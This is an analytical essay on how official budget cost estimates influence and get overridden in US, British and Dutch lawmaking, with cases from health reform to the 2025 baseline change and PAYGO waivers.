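*Inside Statutory Interpretation* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013) reports a survey of 137 people, drawn from about 650 lawyers who worked for congressional committees or for the two offices that draft bills. Of the 137, 54 worked for Democrats, 52 for Republicans and 31 for neither. Each person answered 171 questions aloud, with about 70 per cent of the interviews held face to face, and together they added more than 4,000 comments.

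In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Bressman and Gluck mostly asked legislative drafters about the rules that judges use to interpret statutes. The drafters kept raising other influences on their work, including the budget score, which the study's second article describes as having an enormous effect on the wording of laws. Sarin quotes a drafter who said that in tax and spending programmes "you live and die by the score". Another said that staff get a number in advance and "work back and retrofit the policy to the score".

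Because the drafters mostly volunteered these remarks, the survey can't show what share of bills staff rewrite for this reason. The drafters who agreed to talk were also older than their colleagues and had attended higher-ranked law schools. Drafters know why the text changed, but their accounts of why members voted as they did are less reliable.

Much of the reliance on official estimates is required by rules. Lynch and Gravelle (2023) note in *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* that Congress generally uses estimates from CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) to decide whether a bill complies with its budget rules. The rules matter most in reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. A reconciliation bill has to meet financial targets, and it may not increase deficits after the period it covers. If CBO estimates that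 a bill breaks these rules, its drafters have to change it, even if they think the estimate is wrong.

Congressional staff can also try for a better estimate by making small changes to a bill's text and asking again, as *How to Reform the CBO and JCT* describes. CBO produces thousands of informal estimates a year, and National Taxpayers Union's *Strengthening the Congressional Budget Office Will Improve Cost Estimates* (2024) says that members often request them to get a favourable score. Members also compete for the analysts' time. After a hearing in November 2025, Representative Buddy Carter asked CBO's director to commit to prioritising a bill on cancer treatments, according to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026).

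Nobody seems to have measured how much a score changes a bill's chance of passing. Comparing cheap and expensive bills would mislead, because expensive bills differ in many other ways and committees have usually rewritten the bills that would score worst before any formal estimate exists. The closest statistical evidence is about press attention. Sarin cites the political scientist Philip Rocco, who found that the New York Times mentioned CBO more often in years with larger deficits. A better test would look at bills whose scores changed for a reason unrelated to their content, such as a new economic forecast between the committee stage and the vote.

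Several major laws had estimated costs just under a limit. JCT put the 2017 tax law at $1.46 trillion, just under the $1.5 trillion Congress had allowed, and CBO's estimate for the 2003 drug benefit was $5 billion below its limit. This suggests that drafters aim for the limit, but it doesn't show what Congress would have passed without one. The American Prospect (2020) points out that Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid all became law before CBO existed. Nobody knows whether a ten-year cost estimate would have stopped them.

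### Three American health reforms

President Clinton's health plan of 1993 would have made employers pay for their workers' insurance, which most people would have bought through new regional bodies called alliances. The administration expected the plan to reduce deficits by $59 billion from 1995 to 2000. In February 1994 CBO estimated that the plan would instead increase deficits by $74 billion, though it expected savings later. CBO also decided that the premiums people paid to the alliances belonged in the federal budget, which helped opponents present the plan as a huge expansion of government.

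The plan never reached a floor vote in either chamber. Levy, in *CBO Scoring of Secondary Effects*, writes that many people involved blamed much of its failure on CBO's estimate. But they had a reason to blame CBO, since insurers and small businesses also campaigned against the plan and Democrats in Congress had rival plans.

If members turned against the plan because CBO estimated that it would add to the deficit, they gave the estimate too much weight. The two estimates differed by $133 billion over six years, roughly 2 per cent of expected national health spending. CBO's estimate for the far less sweeping Affordable Care Act was 43 per cent too high for 2016. No model could have reliably predicted whether Clinton's plan would raise or lower the deficit in its first years.

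Democrats remembered this when they wrote the Affordable Care Act. In September 2009 President Obama told Congress that his plan would cost around $900 billion over ten years. No law set that limit, but Senate leaders tried to stay within it. The Senate Finance Committee's bill would have started the insurance subsidies in July 2013. The version that went to the floor delayed them until January 2014, which removed half a year of spending from the ten-year total. CBO's final estimate for the coverage provisions was $938 billion before penalties and other receipts, or $788 billion after them.

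CBO's rules on what counts as government activity also changed the law. Some senators wanted insurers to spend at least 90 per cent of premiums on medical care or refund the difference. In December 2009 CBO said that this rule would leave private insurers so little freedom that CBO would treat their business as part of the federal budget. That would have greatly increased the bill's apparent size while adding almost nothing to what taxpayers paid. The law set the minimum at 80 or 85 per cent, depending on the type of plan.

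In hindsight, working to the limit kept the subsidies less generous than necessary, because CBO's 2010 estimates of their cost were too high. Congress could have made the subsidies more generous and still spent about what it had planned. The room for an increase was smaller than the error, though, because more generous subsidies would also have attracted more people. Congress couldn't have known in 2010 that the estimates were too high, but it could have known that an error of this size was likely. It could have required a review of the subsidies once real enrolment figures were available.

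The estimate also became part of a legal dispute. The Act offers subsidies for plans bought on an exchange "established by the State", but many states left the federal government to run their exchanges. Opponents argued that people in those states could not receive subsidies, while CBO had assumed that they could. Gluck (2012), in *The “CBO Canon” and the Debate Over Tax Credits*, proposed that courts should read an ambiguous law in the way that best fits the assumptions behind its CBO score, since Congress had relied on them. The Supreme Court upheld the subsidies in 2015 because of the Act's overall design.

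The 2017 Republican bills to repeal the Affordable Care Act make it easier to separate the effect of budget rules from the effect of belief in the estimates. In March, CBO estimated that the House bill would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years, which satisfied the budget rules. It also estimated that 24 million more people would be uninsured in 2026, but no rule attached a consequence to that number. Any influence it had came from members who believed it or feared how voters would react to it.

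House leaders withdrew the bill later that month, then passed an amended version in May by 217 votes to 213, before CBO had estimated the effect of the changes. In June, Senator Susan Collins announced that she opposed the Senate's bill and cited CBO's estimate that 22 million more people would be uninsured. A much smaller bill, which mainly ended the penalties for people without insurance and for employers who didn't offer it, failed by 49 votes to 51 in July. In September, John McCain refused to support a last attempt, partly because CBO couldn't finish a full estimate before the vote. His decision is good evidence of reliance by belief, because he wanted to know how many people the bill would help or hurt before he voted.

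Most Republican senators voted for repeal anyway. Tim Scott of South Carolina said in March that he didn't "put that much weight" on the score, according to *Republican Lawmakers Have History Of Criticizing The Congressional Budget Office* (2021), which the progressive campaign group Accountable.US compiled to show Republican inconsistency. Democrats can be selective too. In December 2019 CBO estimated that a bill to let Medicare negotiate drug prices would save more than enough to pay for new dental, hearing and sight benefits. Sick Note's *Phil Rocco on the Democrats’ trick handcuffs* recounts how, when the idea returned in 2021, conservative Democrats who opposed it pointed to another part of the same analysis, in which CBO estimated that lower prices would lead companies to develop about eight fewer new drugs in the first decade and thirty fewer in the next.

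Researchers use the term "selective adherence" for following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already thinks. It makes the influence of estimates hard to judge from speeches. A senator who quotes a CBO estimate may have changed her mind because of it, or she may be using it to justify a decision she had already made.

CBO's coverage estimates of 2017 were probably too high. As Ethics and Public Policy Center (2017) explains, CBO consulted the budget committees and measured the House bill against its March 2016 baseline, although it had since lowered its projection of marketplace enrolment. It also overestimated how strongly people would respond to the mandate penalty. This second error mattered most for the July bill, because almost all of the 16 million people in that estimate came from ending the penalty. The larger bills also made deep cuts to Medicaid, so they would have left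 many millions more people uninsured even after a big correction. Senators therefore had good reason to oppose the larger bills over coverage losses, but those who opposed the July bill for the same reason were relying on the weakest part of the model.

### Welfare cuts sized to a forecast

British ministers have less room to dispute the official forecast. The Office for Budget Responsibility's forecast is the government's own, so a Chancellor can't respond to an unfavourable one by presenting a more favourable Treasury forecast.

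In October 2024 the OBR expected the government to meet its main borrowing rule with £9.9 billion to spare. By March 2025, before any new measures, it expected the government to miss the rule by £4.1 billion. On 18 March ministers announced cuts to disability and health benefits that they expected to save more than £5 billion a year by 2029-30. Newspapers reported that the OBR had estimated savings about £1.6 billion lower. Eight days later the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced further cuts, including a freeze until 2030 on a payment for new claimants who are too ill to work. The OBR estimated that the revised package would save £4.8 billion. Together with her other measures, it restored the margin to £9.9 billion, the same as in October.

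Reeves treated the estimate as far more precise than it was. The OBR gave the government only a 54 per cent chance of meeting the rule. Its forecast of borrowing in 2024-25, made just before that year began, was £65 billion too low. The previous attempt to save money by tightening the medical test for disability benefit, the Personal Independence Payment, had ended with higher spending. She could also have met the rule with a margin a few billion pounds smaller than the one she restored, though this might have worried investors.

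A different official estimate then helped to undo the package. On the day of Reeves's statement, the Department for Work and Pensions estimated that the changes would put 250,000 more people into relative poverty by 2029-30, including 50,000 children. More than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment that cited those figures and would have stopped the bill. Ministers agreed to protect existing claimants, and the department lowered its estimate to 150,000. During the debate on 1 July 2025, the government dropped the planned change to the disability test, which eliminated nearly all of the savings.

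No procedure required anyone to act on the poverty estimate, so, like the coverage estimates of 2017, it could influence policy only if people believed it or were embarrassed by it. The MPs also objected that the government hadn't consulted disabled people and that most of the money for helping claimants into work would arrive years after the cuts. The estimate was rough. It ignored claimants who might find jobs, which pushed it up, and gave ministers credit for cancelling an earlier plan that had never taken effect, which pushed it down. The MPs' reliance on it still looks more sensible than the Chancellor's use of the costing, because their argument needed only a large number of people to lose income, and an error of 100,000 wouldn't have changed it.

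### Dutch parties that decline the test

In the Netherlands, parties can choose whether to have the CPB cost their manifestos. Participating parties see preliminary results and can revise their plans to suit the model before publication, much as a congressional committee does with a bill.

Most established parties submit their plans to the CPB, which suggests that they expect voters or journalists to mind if they don't. But in the November 2023 election, Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom and Pieter Omtzigt's New Social Contract both declined. Wilders's party came first, Omtzigt's few-months-old party came fourth, and both joined the coalition that took office in 2024. A party could therefore win without the CPB's assessment, though we can't tell from the result whether either would have done better with a costed manifesto.

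Once in government, the same parties had to base their budget on the CPB's projections, as the 2013 law requires. The law therefore made them rely on projections that, less than a year earlier, they had not believed enough to rely on by choice.

### When the number becomes a target

If a rule attaches consequences to an estimate, people have a reason to change the estimate without changing much else. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set yearly deficit limits that were supposed to reach zero by 1991, and it required automatic cuts if forecasters expected the deficit to exceed the limit. Sarin reports that Congress and the White House avoided most of the cuts, partly through accounting tricks. Forecasters could also help avoid cuts by assuming slightly faster economic growth. She cites a finding that CBO's later corrections for economic and technical errors more than quadrupled in the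 following decade, which suggests that the limits pressured forecasters to be optimistic.

In 1990 Congress replaced the deficit limits with a rule that new laws must not increase deficits over five years. Members responded by moving costs outside the five years. Robert Reischauer, then CBO's director, told a House committee in 1993 that this became easier each year, because the period always ended in 1995.

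A sunset, a date on which a law expires, serves the same purpose. The 2017 tax law made its main cut for companies permanent but ended most of the cuts for individuals after 2025, which kept the estimated cost within the $1.5 trillion limit and avoided adding to deficits after the ten-year period. Sarin cites an estimate by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, that the law could cost $2.2 trillion without such devices. JCT's score correctly reflected the law as written, but it depended on the cuts expiring. Many of the people who voted for the law hoped the cuts would be extended, as they were in 2025.

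Sunsets can also backfire. In November 2021 the House passed President Biden's Build Back Better bill, which extended a larger child tax credit for only one year. Republicans asked CBO what the bill would cost if its main temporary programmes became permanent, and CBO estimated that this version would add about $3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, cited CBO's work when he rejected the bill in December. He was right that the official score understated what the bill's supporters wanted to spend. The larger credit expired at the end of the month.

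Some savings exist only in the baseline, the forecast against which CBO measures the effects of new laws. In November 2020 the Trump administration issued a rule that would have banned most of the rebates that drug makers pay to Medicare's private drug plans. CBO expected the rule to increase federal spending by raising premiums, and had to include it in the baseline, so postponing the rule would count as a saving. The new administration didn't want the rule, and Congress postponed it in three laws in 2021 and 2022. Congress counted about $190 billion in savings from these delays, including roughly $50 billion towards the cost of new infrastructure. The rule never took effect, so the government never spent the money that Congress counted as saved.

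The Affordable Care Act included a tax on expensive employer health plans, due to begin in 2018. CBO expected it to raise $32 billion in its first two years. Congress delayed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. Similarly, official forecasts in Britain assumed for years that fuel duty would rise with inflation, because that was the government's stated policy, but the Chancellor cancelled the rise every year from 2011 to 2025.

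In each of these cases the scorers did what their rules required. The officials and legislators who treated the total as a measure of what the government would really spend were at fault, and most of them probably knew it wasn't one. They used the number to satisfy a procedure or to make a point in a debate, and it didn't need to be realistic for either purpose.

### Is the scoring process biased?

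Beyond gaming, Sarin argues that the scoring rules are not neutral, though she accepts that the scorers are. Congress developed scoring because it worried about deficits, so the process measures short-term costs well and does little else. This disadvantages programmes with slow or non-financial benefits, and she thinks it helps to explain why Congress finds it easier to cut taxes for rich people and large companies than to invest in children.

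Child benefits are one of Sarin's main examples. When Congress enlarged the child tax credit for 2021, researchers at Columbia University estimated that the change reduced child poverty by 43 per cent that year. A cost estimate leaves out such effects. Universal preschool, another part of Build Back Better, appeared in the debate as a cost of $109 billion over a decade. To produce that figure, CBO had to guess which states would take part and how many parents would enrol their children. Sarin thinks CBO could also report effects on families, as it did when it estimated how many people would gain health insurance.

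This shows that scores leave out benefits, but not that the omission decides votes. Congress enlarged the child credit in March 2021 knowing the cost. When Manchin refused to extend it, he also had objections that a fuller estimate might not have answered, such as inflation and the lack of a work requirement. The rules restrict some conservative policies too. The 2017 tax cuts for individuals had an end date because of the limit on later deficits. Still, Congress eventually extended those cuts, while the larger child credit lapsed.

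Defenders reply that narrow rules keep scorers honest. Estimates of preschool's benefits depend on research with wide margins of error, and any sponsor of a bill can find a study that predicts large returns. If CBO could count those returns, members would press it to use the studies that favored their bills, just as the deficit limits of the 1980s put pressure on forecasters. Both parties accept CBO's figures partly because it applies the same conventions to everyone. Sarin largely agrees about why they trust CBO, and she leaves open whether the scorers or some other body should measure the wider effects.

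Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) examine one of these conventions, the exclusion of a bill's effects on the size of the economy. They note that CBO and JCT have become better at analysing such effects, but have analysed them for only a limited number of bills and have usually published the results separately from the official estimate, which gets most of the attention. Including these effects has support from both sides, as Douglas Elmendorf ran CBO under a Democratic Congress and Glenn Hubbard advised a Republican president. It would also bring disputes, however. CBO assumes that federal investment earns about half the return of private investment, and The American Prospect (2023) has already attacked the agency's treatment of public investment.

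Sarin's case is stronger on tax enforcement, because the effect left out of the score is government revenue. If Congress gives the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) an extra $100 million for audits, the auditors will probably collect more than that in unpaid tax. But under guidelines that Congress and the White House agreed with the scorers, the official score includes only the $100 million in spending. Levy, who interviewed thirteen current or former budget staff, argues that this leads Congress to spend too little on enforcement, because under a spending limit every dollar for auditors comes out of a more popular programme. Congress has sometimes allowed extra enforcement money above the limit, with mixed results.

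The amounts left out of official estimates can be large. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the IRS about $80 billion over ten years. CBO expected the Act to reduce deficits by $238 billion, with about $180 billion of that coming from stricter tax enforcement. The official total left out the $180 billion, which CBO published separately.

The argument for the guideline is that, without it, Congress could spend the expected revenue immediately and cut the auditors' budget a year later. Congress did later cut the budget, taking back about half of the $80 billion by 2025, which will reduce the revenue. Counting the full $180 billion in 2022 would have let Congress spend some revenue that later Congresses gave up by cutting the budget.

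However, the guideline also makes cuts to enforcement look like savings. In November 2023, House Republicans proposed to pay for $14.3 billion of aid to Israel by cutting the same amount from the IRS. CBO estimated that the IRS would collect $26.8 billion less as a result, so the cut would increase deficits by $12.5 billion. Members had that estimate before they voted, and the House passed the bill 226 to 196.

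## How often, and by what means, do governments set estimates aside?

An override is a decision to act against an estimate or remove its consequences, such as the House vote to pay for aid to Israel by cutting the tax authority's budget. Voting for an expensive programme is not in itself an override, because legislators can accept the estimate and still think the programme is worth the money, as many did when Congress enlarged the child tax credit in 2021.

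Officials have overridden estimates in five main ways.

| Kind of override | What officials do | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the forecast | Argue that the estimate is wrong | Senators' criticism of CBO in 2025 |
| Changing the baseline | Measure the reform against a different projection | US tax law of 2025 |
| Waiving the consequence | Leave the number alone but cancel what the law requires because of it | US pay-as-you-go law since 2010 |
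| Not asking | Announce a policy, or vote on it, without an estimate | British mini-budget of 2022 |
| Suppressing the estimate | Keep an existing estimate from the people who are deciding | Medicare drug benefit of 2003 |

### Rejecting the forecast

On 30 June 2025, as the Senate prepared to vote on a large tax bill, its Republican leader, John Thune, attacked CBO's record, saying that after the 2017 tax cuts it had underestimated federal revenue by $1.5 trillion and economic growth by 5.4 per cent, according to the Congressional Record. These figures compare CBO's national projections with what happened, so they can't show that the tax cuts caused the gap. High inflation in 2021 and 2022, for example, raised wages, profits and the tax due on them.

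The same day, Mike Crapo, the Republican who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, dismissed an estimate that a Democrat had requested, complaining that CBO always gives members the scores they ask for. In the same speech he relied on another CBO estimate of the same bill, which showed that it would reduce the deficit. This looks like selective adherence, since the same analysts produced both estimates.

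Rejecting an estimate in a speech has little legal effect. Congress's budget rules use the official estimates whether or not a senator believes them, so a majority that wants to get a costly bill past the rules has to do more than dispute the estimate. In Britain, the Treasury's charter for the OBR allows a Chancellor to disagree with a forecast if they explain why to Parliament, but in practice, Chancellors have adopted the OBR's numbers.

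### Changing the baseline

Most of the 2017 tax cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* explains how the choice of baseline changes the apparent cost of extending them. A current-law baseline assumes that expiring laws expire, so an extension would appear to cost about $4 trillion over ten years. A current-policy baseline assumes that Congress extends the cuts, so an extension would appear to cost nothing. The government would collect the same taxes and borrow the same amount under either baseline.

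Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so they used reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. The Byrd rule restricts what a reconciliation bill can contain. Senators can strike out a provision that increases deficits in any year after the period the bill covers, unless savings in the same part of the bill offset the increase. They can also strike out costly provisions if a committee exceeds the limit Congress has set for it. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025). Against a current-law baseline, Republicans would have had to find trillions of dollars in savings or let the tax cuts expire again.

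They began to change the baseline in April, in the budget resolution, the plan that Congress must adopt before it can use reconciliation. One clause of the U.S. Congress's *H. Con. Res. 14* let the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, Lindsey Graham, use "more realistic assumptions regarding current tax policy", and another made the chairman's own estimates decisive. The Senate adopted the resolution by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 214, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.Con.Res. 14* (2025).

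The resolution allowed the House tax committee to add $4.5 trillion to deficits and the Senate Finance Committee to add $1.5 trillion, but the Senate limit excluded the extension of the 2017 tax cuts. Roll Call's *'Current policy' debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* put the extension at $3.7 trillion, so the Senate could in effect pass $5.2 trillion of tax cuts. Some Republicans disliked the method. Senator Bill Cassidy compared it to opening Pandora's box, though he voted for the resolution.

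In June Graham added the extension of 26 provisions of the 2017 law to the baseline. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated their value, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) scored the bill against the new baseline. CBO's *Cost Estimate* (2025) found that the bill would reduce deficits by $508 billion over ten years. CBO also scored the bill against its usual baseline and found that it would increase deficits by nearly $3.3 trillion, as the Associated Press (2025) reported. The difference of about $3.8 trillion is roughly the value of the tax cuts that Graham had moved into the baseline.

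The Senate still had to settle which estimate counted. To do this, Thune raised a point of order, a formal objection that a measure breaks the rules, against his own amendment, which contained the whole bill. He wanted the presiding senator to reject the objection, and the senator did. The Congressional Record shows that the presiding senator relied on section 312 of the Budget Act, under which the Budget Committee's estimates determine a bill's budgetary effects. He concluded that he could find a violation only if the committee's chairman said there was one.

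Democrats appealed. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, asked whether the Senate had ever used anything other than a current-law baseline to enforce these rules on a reconciliation bill. The presiding officer said it had not. He also confirmed that the tax part of the bill used a current-policy baseline for taxes and a current-law baseline for health programmes such as Medicaid.

On 30 June the Senate upheld the ruling by 53 votes to 47. Thune then objected again, this time about the Finance Committee's limit of $1.5 trillion, and the presiding officer rejected the objection for the same reason. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, produced a letter in which CBO's director estimated that the Finance Committee's part of the bill would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits by 2034, and more in later years. The Senate upheld the second ruling by the same margin.

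The first ruling mattered more than the votes that followed, because overturning a ruling on the Byrd rule takes 60 votes. If the presiding officer had ruled the other way, Republicans would have needed 60 votes to overturn it. Presiding officers usually follow the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, an unelected expert on procedure. Graham told the Senate that the parliamentarian had left the choice of baseline to him, and his spokeswoman told the Washington Examiner that "we consider this matter settled". The Senate then adopted the amendment by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie (Congressional Record, 2025).

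Republicans argued that Democrats had used current-policy baselines too. When Congress made most of President Bush's tax cuts permanent at the end of 2012, the official cost estimate was nearly $4 trillion, but the Obama White House measured the law against current policy and said it would reduce deficits by more than $600 billion. In 2021 Democrats told CBO to assume that Head Start, a preschool programme, would continue, which lowered the apparent cost of another bill by about $19 billion. Roll Call reports that the Senate never took up that provision. Neither case is a full precedent, because the White House used current policy in 2012 to describe a law, not to get it past a budget rule, and the Head Start change was far smaller.

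A current-policy baseline can be the better prediction of what Congress will do, and Congress did extend the 2017 cuts. The stronger objection to the 2025 decision is inconsistency. In 2017 the tax law met its $1.5 trillion limit because most of the cuts for individuals would expire. In 2025 the Senate treated extending them as free, so the cost of continuing the cuts after 2025 never counted against either year's limit. Graham's change also covered only provisions of the 2017 tax law. An increase in health insurance subsidies was due to expire at the same time, but it stayed on a current-law baseline, so extending it would still have appeared as a cost.

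### Waiving the consequence

Graham's baseline applied only to Senate rules. The law was still measured in the usual way under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, which aims to make Congress pay for new tax cuts and benefits.

Under the 2010 Act, the White House's Office of Management and Budget keeps two scorecards, one for the effects of new laws over five years and one for ten, and enters the average yearly effect on each. If one session's laws would add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, it enters $2 billion a year on the first and $4 billion a year on the second. The balances carry over from one session to the next. If either scorecard shows a cost for the coming budget year when a session ends, the president must order automatic spending cuts large enough to remove it, or to remove the larger cost if both do. Social Security and Medicaid are exempt,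 and the cut to Medicare can't exceed 4 per cent.

In an August 2025 letter to senior Democrats, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2025 tax law would have required $415 billion in cuts for 2026. But the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act allowed only $45 billion to come from Medicare, and CBO estimated that the other programmes open to cuts had about $120 billion between them. Even if the government had made all of these cuts, it would have fallen $250 billion short.

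The automatic spending cuts did not happen. The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) shows that the year's laws produced balances of $529 billion a year on one scorecard and $444 billion on the other, measured over slightly longer periods than CBO had used. But in November 2025 Congress passed a law to end a government shutdown, and one sentence in it set both balances to zero.

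Congress has done something similar every time the cuts came close. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) gives the fullest count. From 2010 to 2025, no president ordered an automatic cut under the Act. Congress kept all or part of the effects of 82 laws off the scorecards, and five laws erased existing balances. In total, Congress removed $12.07 trillion from the five-year scorecard and $17.07 trillion from the ten-year one. The two totals cover largely the same laws over different periods, so they can't be added.

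The five largest exclusions, which include tax cuts under both parties and two pandemic relief laws, make up about four fifths of the total amount that Congress kept off the ten-year scorecard. Two laws, one in December 2024 and the other in November 2025, account for nearly all of the wiped balances.

The totals also depend on the baseline. The largest exclusion, $3.9 trillion, is for the same 2012 tax law that the Obama White House counted as a saving. Likewise, the Trump administration said in a footnote to its report on the 2025 scorecards that the 2025 tax law really saved $1.4 trillion. With a current-policy baseline, the total would be much smaller. But the Act prescribes its own baseline, so the figures do show how much Congress would have had to offset under its own rule.

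Congress can't put a waiver in a reconciliation bill, because the Byrd rule also excludes provisions that have no effect on the budget. *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how Congress has used separate laws instead. In 2017, a law enacted on the same day as the tax cuts kept them off the scorecards. After President Biden's pandemic relief law of 2021, Congress moved the balance to the next year's scorecard, later moved it again to 2025, and finally erased it. These separate laws normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so the party that opposed the original bill has usually had to help pass them. It has little reason to refuse, since voters could blame it for cuts to Medicare.

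The rule may still have deterred some smaller bills. When Congress wiped the scorecards in 2018, the laws it had left on them showed net savings of about $55 billion over ten years and $2 billion over five. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because Congress had already excluded the most expensive laws, and each chamber's own rules against bills that add to deficits could also explain the savings. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* claims that the Act has stopped many bills that add to deficits from being considered, but names none. Bills that sponsors dropped early would be hard to trace.

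At least one exclusion made it harder for Congress to spend more. The 2010 Act barred the scorecards from counting any savings from CLASS, the voluntary long-term care insurance that never opened. CBO had estimated those savings at $78.6 billion over ten years, which Congress could otherwise have used to offset other spending.

### Not asking for an estimate

On 23 September 2022 the new British Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts, funded by borrowing, on top of a very expensive scheme to hold down energy bills. The Treasury published its own costings, but there was no forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) of how the measures would affect borrowing and debt. The OBR had sent Kwarteng a draft forecast on 6 September, his first day in the job, and had offered to update it for his announcement, but he didn't ask it to. The law then required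 two forecasts a year but let the Chancellor choose when, and the Treasury called the announcement a "fiscal event" rather than a Budget.

The pound fell to a record low against the dollar on 26 September. Interest rates on long-term government bonds rose so fast that pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed rates up further. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds to stop the spiral. Kwarteng dropped the most criticised tax cut on 3 October and lost his job on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the rest three days later, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation on 20 October. The government finally published an OBR forecast in November, alongside Hunt's plans.

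The missing forecast probably made the reaction worse, because investors had to guess what the OBR would have said and could see that ministers had avoided scrutiny. But interest rates were already rising around the world, many investors objected to the tax cuts, and the pension funds' sales deepened the fall in bond prices. Kwarteng's promise a few days later to publish a forecast didn't calm the markets. A critical forecast on the day might have led to the same crisis, though it might have persuaded him to announce less. The 2024 rule on forecasts for large announcements was a direct response to this episode.

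American legislators have also sometimes voted without an estimate, as the House did in May 2017 on its amended bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act. Joyce's figures on late estimates can't show how often leaders deliberately went ahead without one.

### Suppressing an estimate

In 2003, while Congress was writing the Medicare drug benefit, Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, estimated that it would cost much more than CBO projected. Thomas Scully, who ran Medicare, threatened to fire Foster if he gave his estimates to Congress without permission, and Foster withheld them. The House passed the final bill that November by 220 votes to 215, after Republican leaders held the vote open for nearly three hours to win over members of their own party. Thirteen conservative Republicans had said they would oppose a bill costing more than $400 billion, and Foster's estimate was over $500 billion.

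The public learned of it in January 2004, less than two months after the president signed the law, when the administration put the cost at $534 billion. The health department's inspector general later confirmed that Scully had made the threat but found that he had committed no crime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the department should not have paid Scully's salary, because Congress had banned paying officials who stop a colleague from communicating with Congress.

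Congress's $400 billion limit applied to CBO's estimate, so Foster's figure would not have blocked the bill. It could have defeated the bill only by changing members' minds, though three changed votes would have been enough. The programme later cost less than either estimate, but seeing both would still have shown members how uncertain the cost was. Two teams of government experts disagreed by $139 billion, and CBO's estimate was only $5 billion under the limit.

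### What can and cannot be counted

Waivers are the only kind of override with a nearly complete count, because Congress must pass a law to cancel the automatic cuts. Changes of baseline are also visible. According to the presiding officer's answer to Schumer, the Senate first enforced its reconciliation rules with a baseline other than current law in 2025. Nobody has a comparable count of rejected forecasts, partly because it is hard to say when criticism in a speech becomes a decision to act against an estimate. Suppressed estimates become known only if somebody reveals them, so the known cases are a minimum.

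Even a complete count of overridden estimates wouldn't give the share that governments override, because that also requires knowing how often officials follow an estimate. They often do so in private, as when a committee sees a preliminary score and quietly shrinks its bill. The frequency of overrides also depends on what one counts, as the pay-as-you-go record shows. In the 2025 session, Congress passed 34 laws that the Act covered, of which 13 had effects above $500,000. It excluded part of two of these laws from the pay-as-you-go balance. Measured by the number of laws, waivers were rare until November, when Congress cancelled the whole year's balance in a single sentence.

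It matters whether officials override an estimate openly. In 2025 the larger estimate stayed public, so newspapers reported it, Merkley read from it on the Senate floor, and anyone can compare it with future deficits. House members voted on the drug benefit without access to Foster's estimate. The mini-budget falls between these cases, since everyone knew that a forecast was missing but nobody outside government knew what it would have shown. A change of baseline can also mislead people even when nothing is hidden, because readers can't understand the $508 billion saving unless they know about the switch.

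Openness has not made overrides rare, however. Every pay-as-you-go waiver is in a published law, and Congress has never let the cuts take effect. An open override also does not have to come with a reason. When Congress excludes a measure as an emergency, it gives a reason that voters can assess, but emergencies account for only about a fifth of the $10.2 trillion that it kept off the ten-year scorecard. Most of the rest came from clauses that told the budget office not to record the cost.

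## Do officials do better than the model when they overrule it?

An official can override a model openly, explain the decision well, and still be wrong. To test whether officials predict better than the model they overrule, a researcher needs to know what the model predicted in each case, how far the official departed from it, and what happened. Nobody appears to have collected this information for ministers who reject a model's estimate of a reform's effects, partly because the effect of a single reform is hard to observe. The direct tests come from central banks, companies and courts, where people make the same kind of prediction many times and soon see the results.

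### How such a test works

Suppose a central bank's staff forecast inflation of 3.0 per cent, and its policymakers, after seeing that figure, forecast 3.4 per cent. With many such cases, a researcher can find the value of k that would have made this combined forecast most accurate: staff forecast + k × (policymakers' forecast − staff forecast). If inflation in these cases averages 3.4 per cent, k is 1 and the policymakers were right to depart from the staff forecast. If it averages 3.0 per cent, k is 0 and their departure added nothing. If it averages 3.1 per cent, k is 0.25, so they moved in the right direction but four times as far as they should have.

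Officials' decisions can make it hard to tell whether they or the model predicted better, because those decisions affect the outcome. Policymakers who expect inflation of 3.4 per cent may raise interest rates, and inflation may then come in at 3.0 per cent because they did. In a criminal court, a judge may detain someone whom a computer recommended releasing, and nobody will learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

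### Central bankers and their staff

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, comes close to the ideal test. About a week before each meeting, Federal Reserve staff economists give the committee a forecast of growth, unemployment and inflation. For decades members have also made their own forecasts, which the Fed sends to Congress twice a year. By then they have seen the staff forecast and could copy it, so any difference is a small override.

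In *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), Christina and David Romer compared the two sets of forecasts from 1979 to 2001. For inflation and unemployment, the most accurate mix put almost all the weight on the staff forecasts, so k was about zero. The results for growth were less clear. The Romers suggested that committee members should take the staff forecast as given and focus on choosing policy. They also found signs that members had acted on their own forecasts when they set interest rates, in which case the poor adjustments affected the economy. Christina Romer told the Minneapolis Fed that the study was a first pass with limited data.

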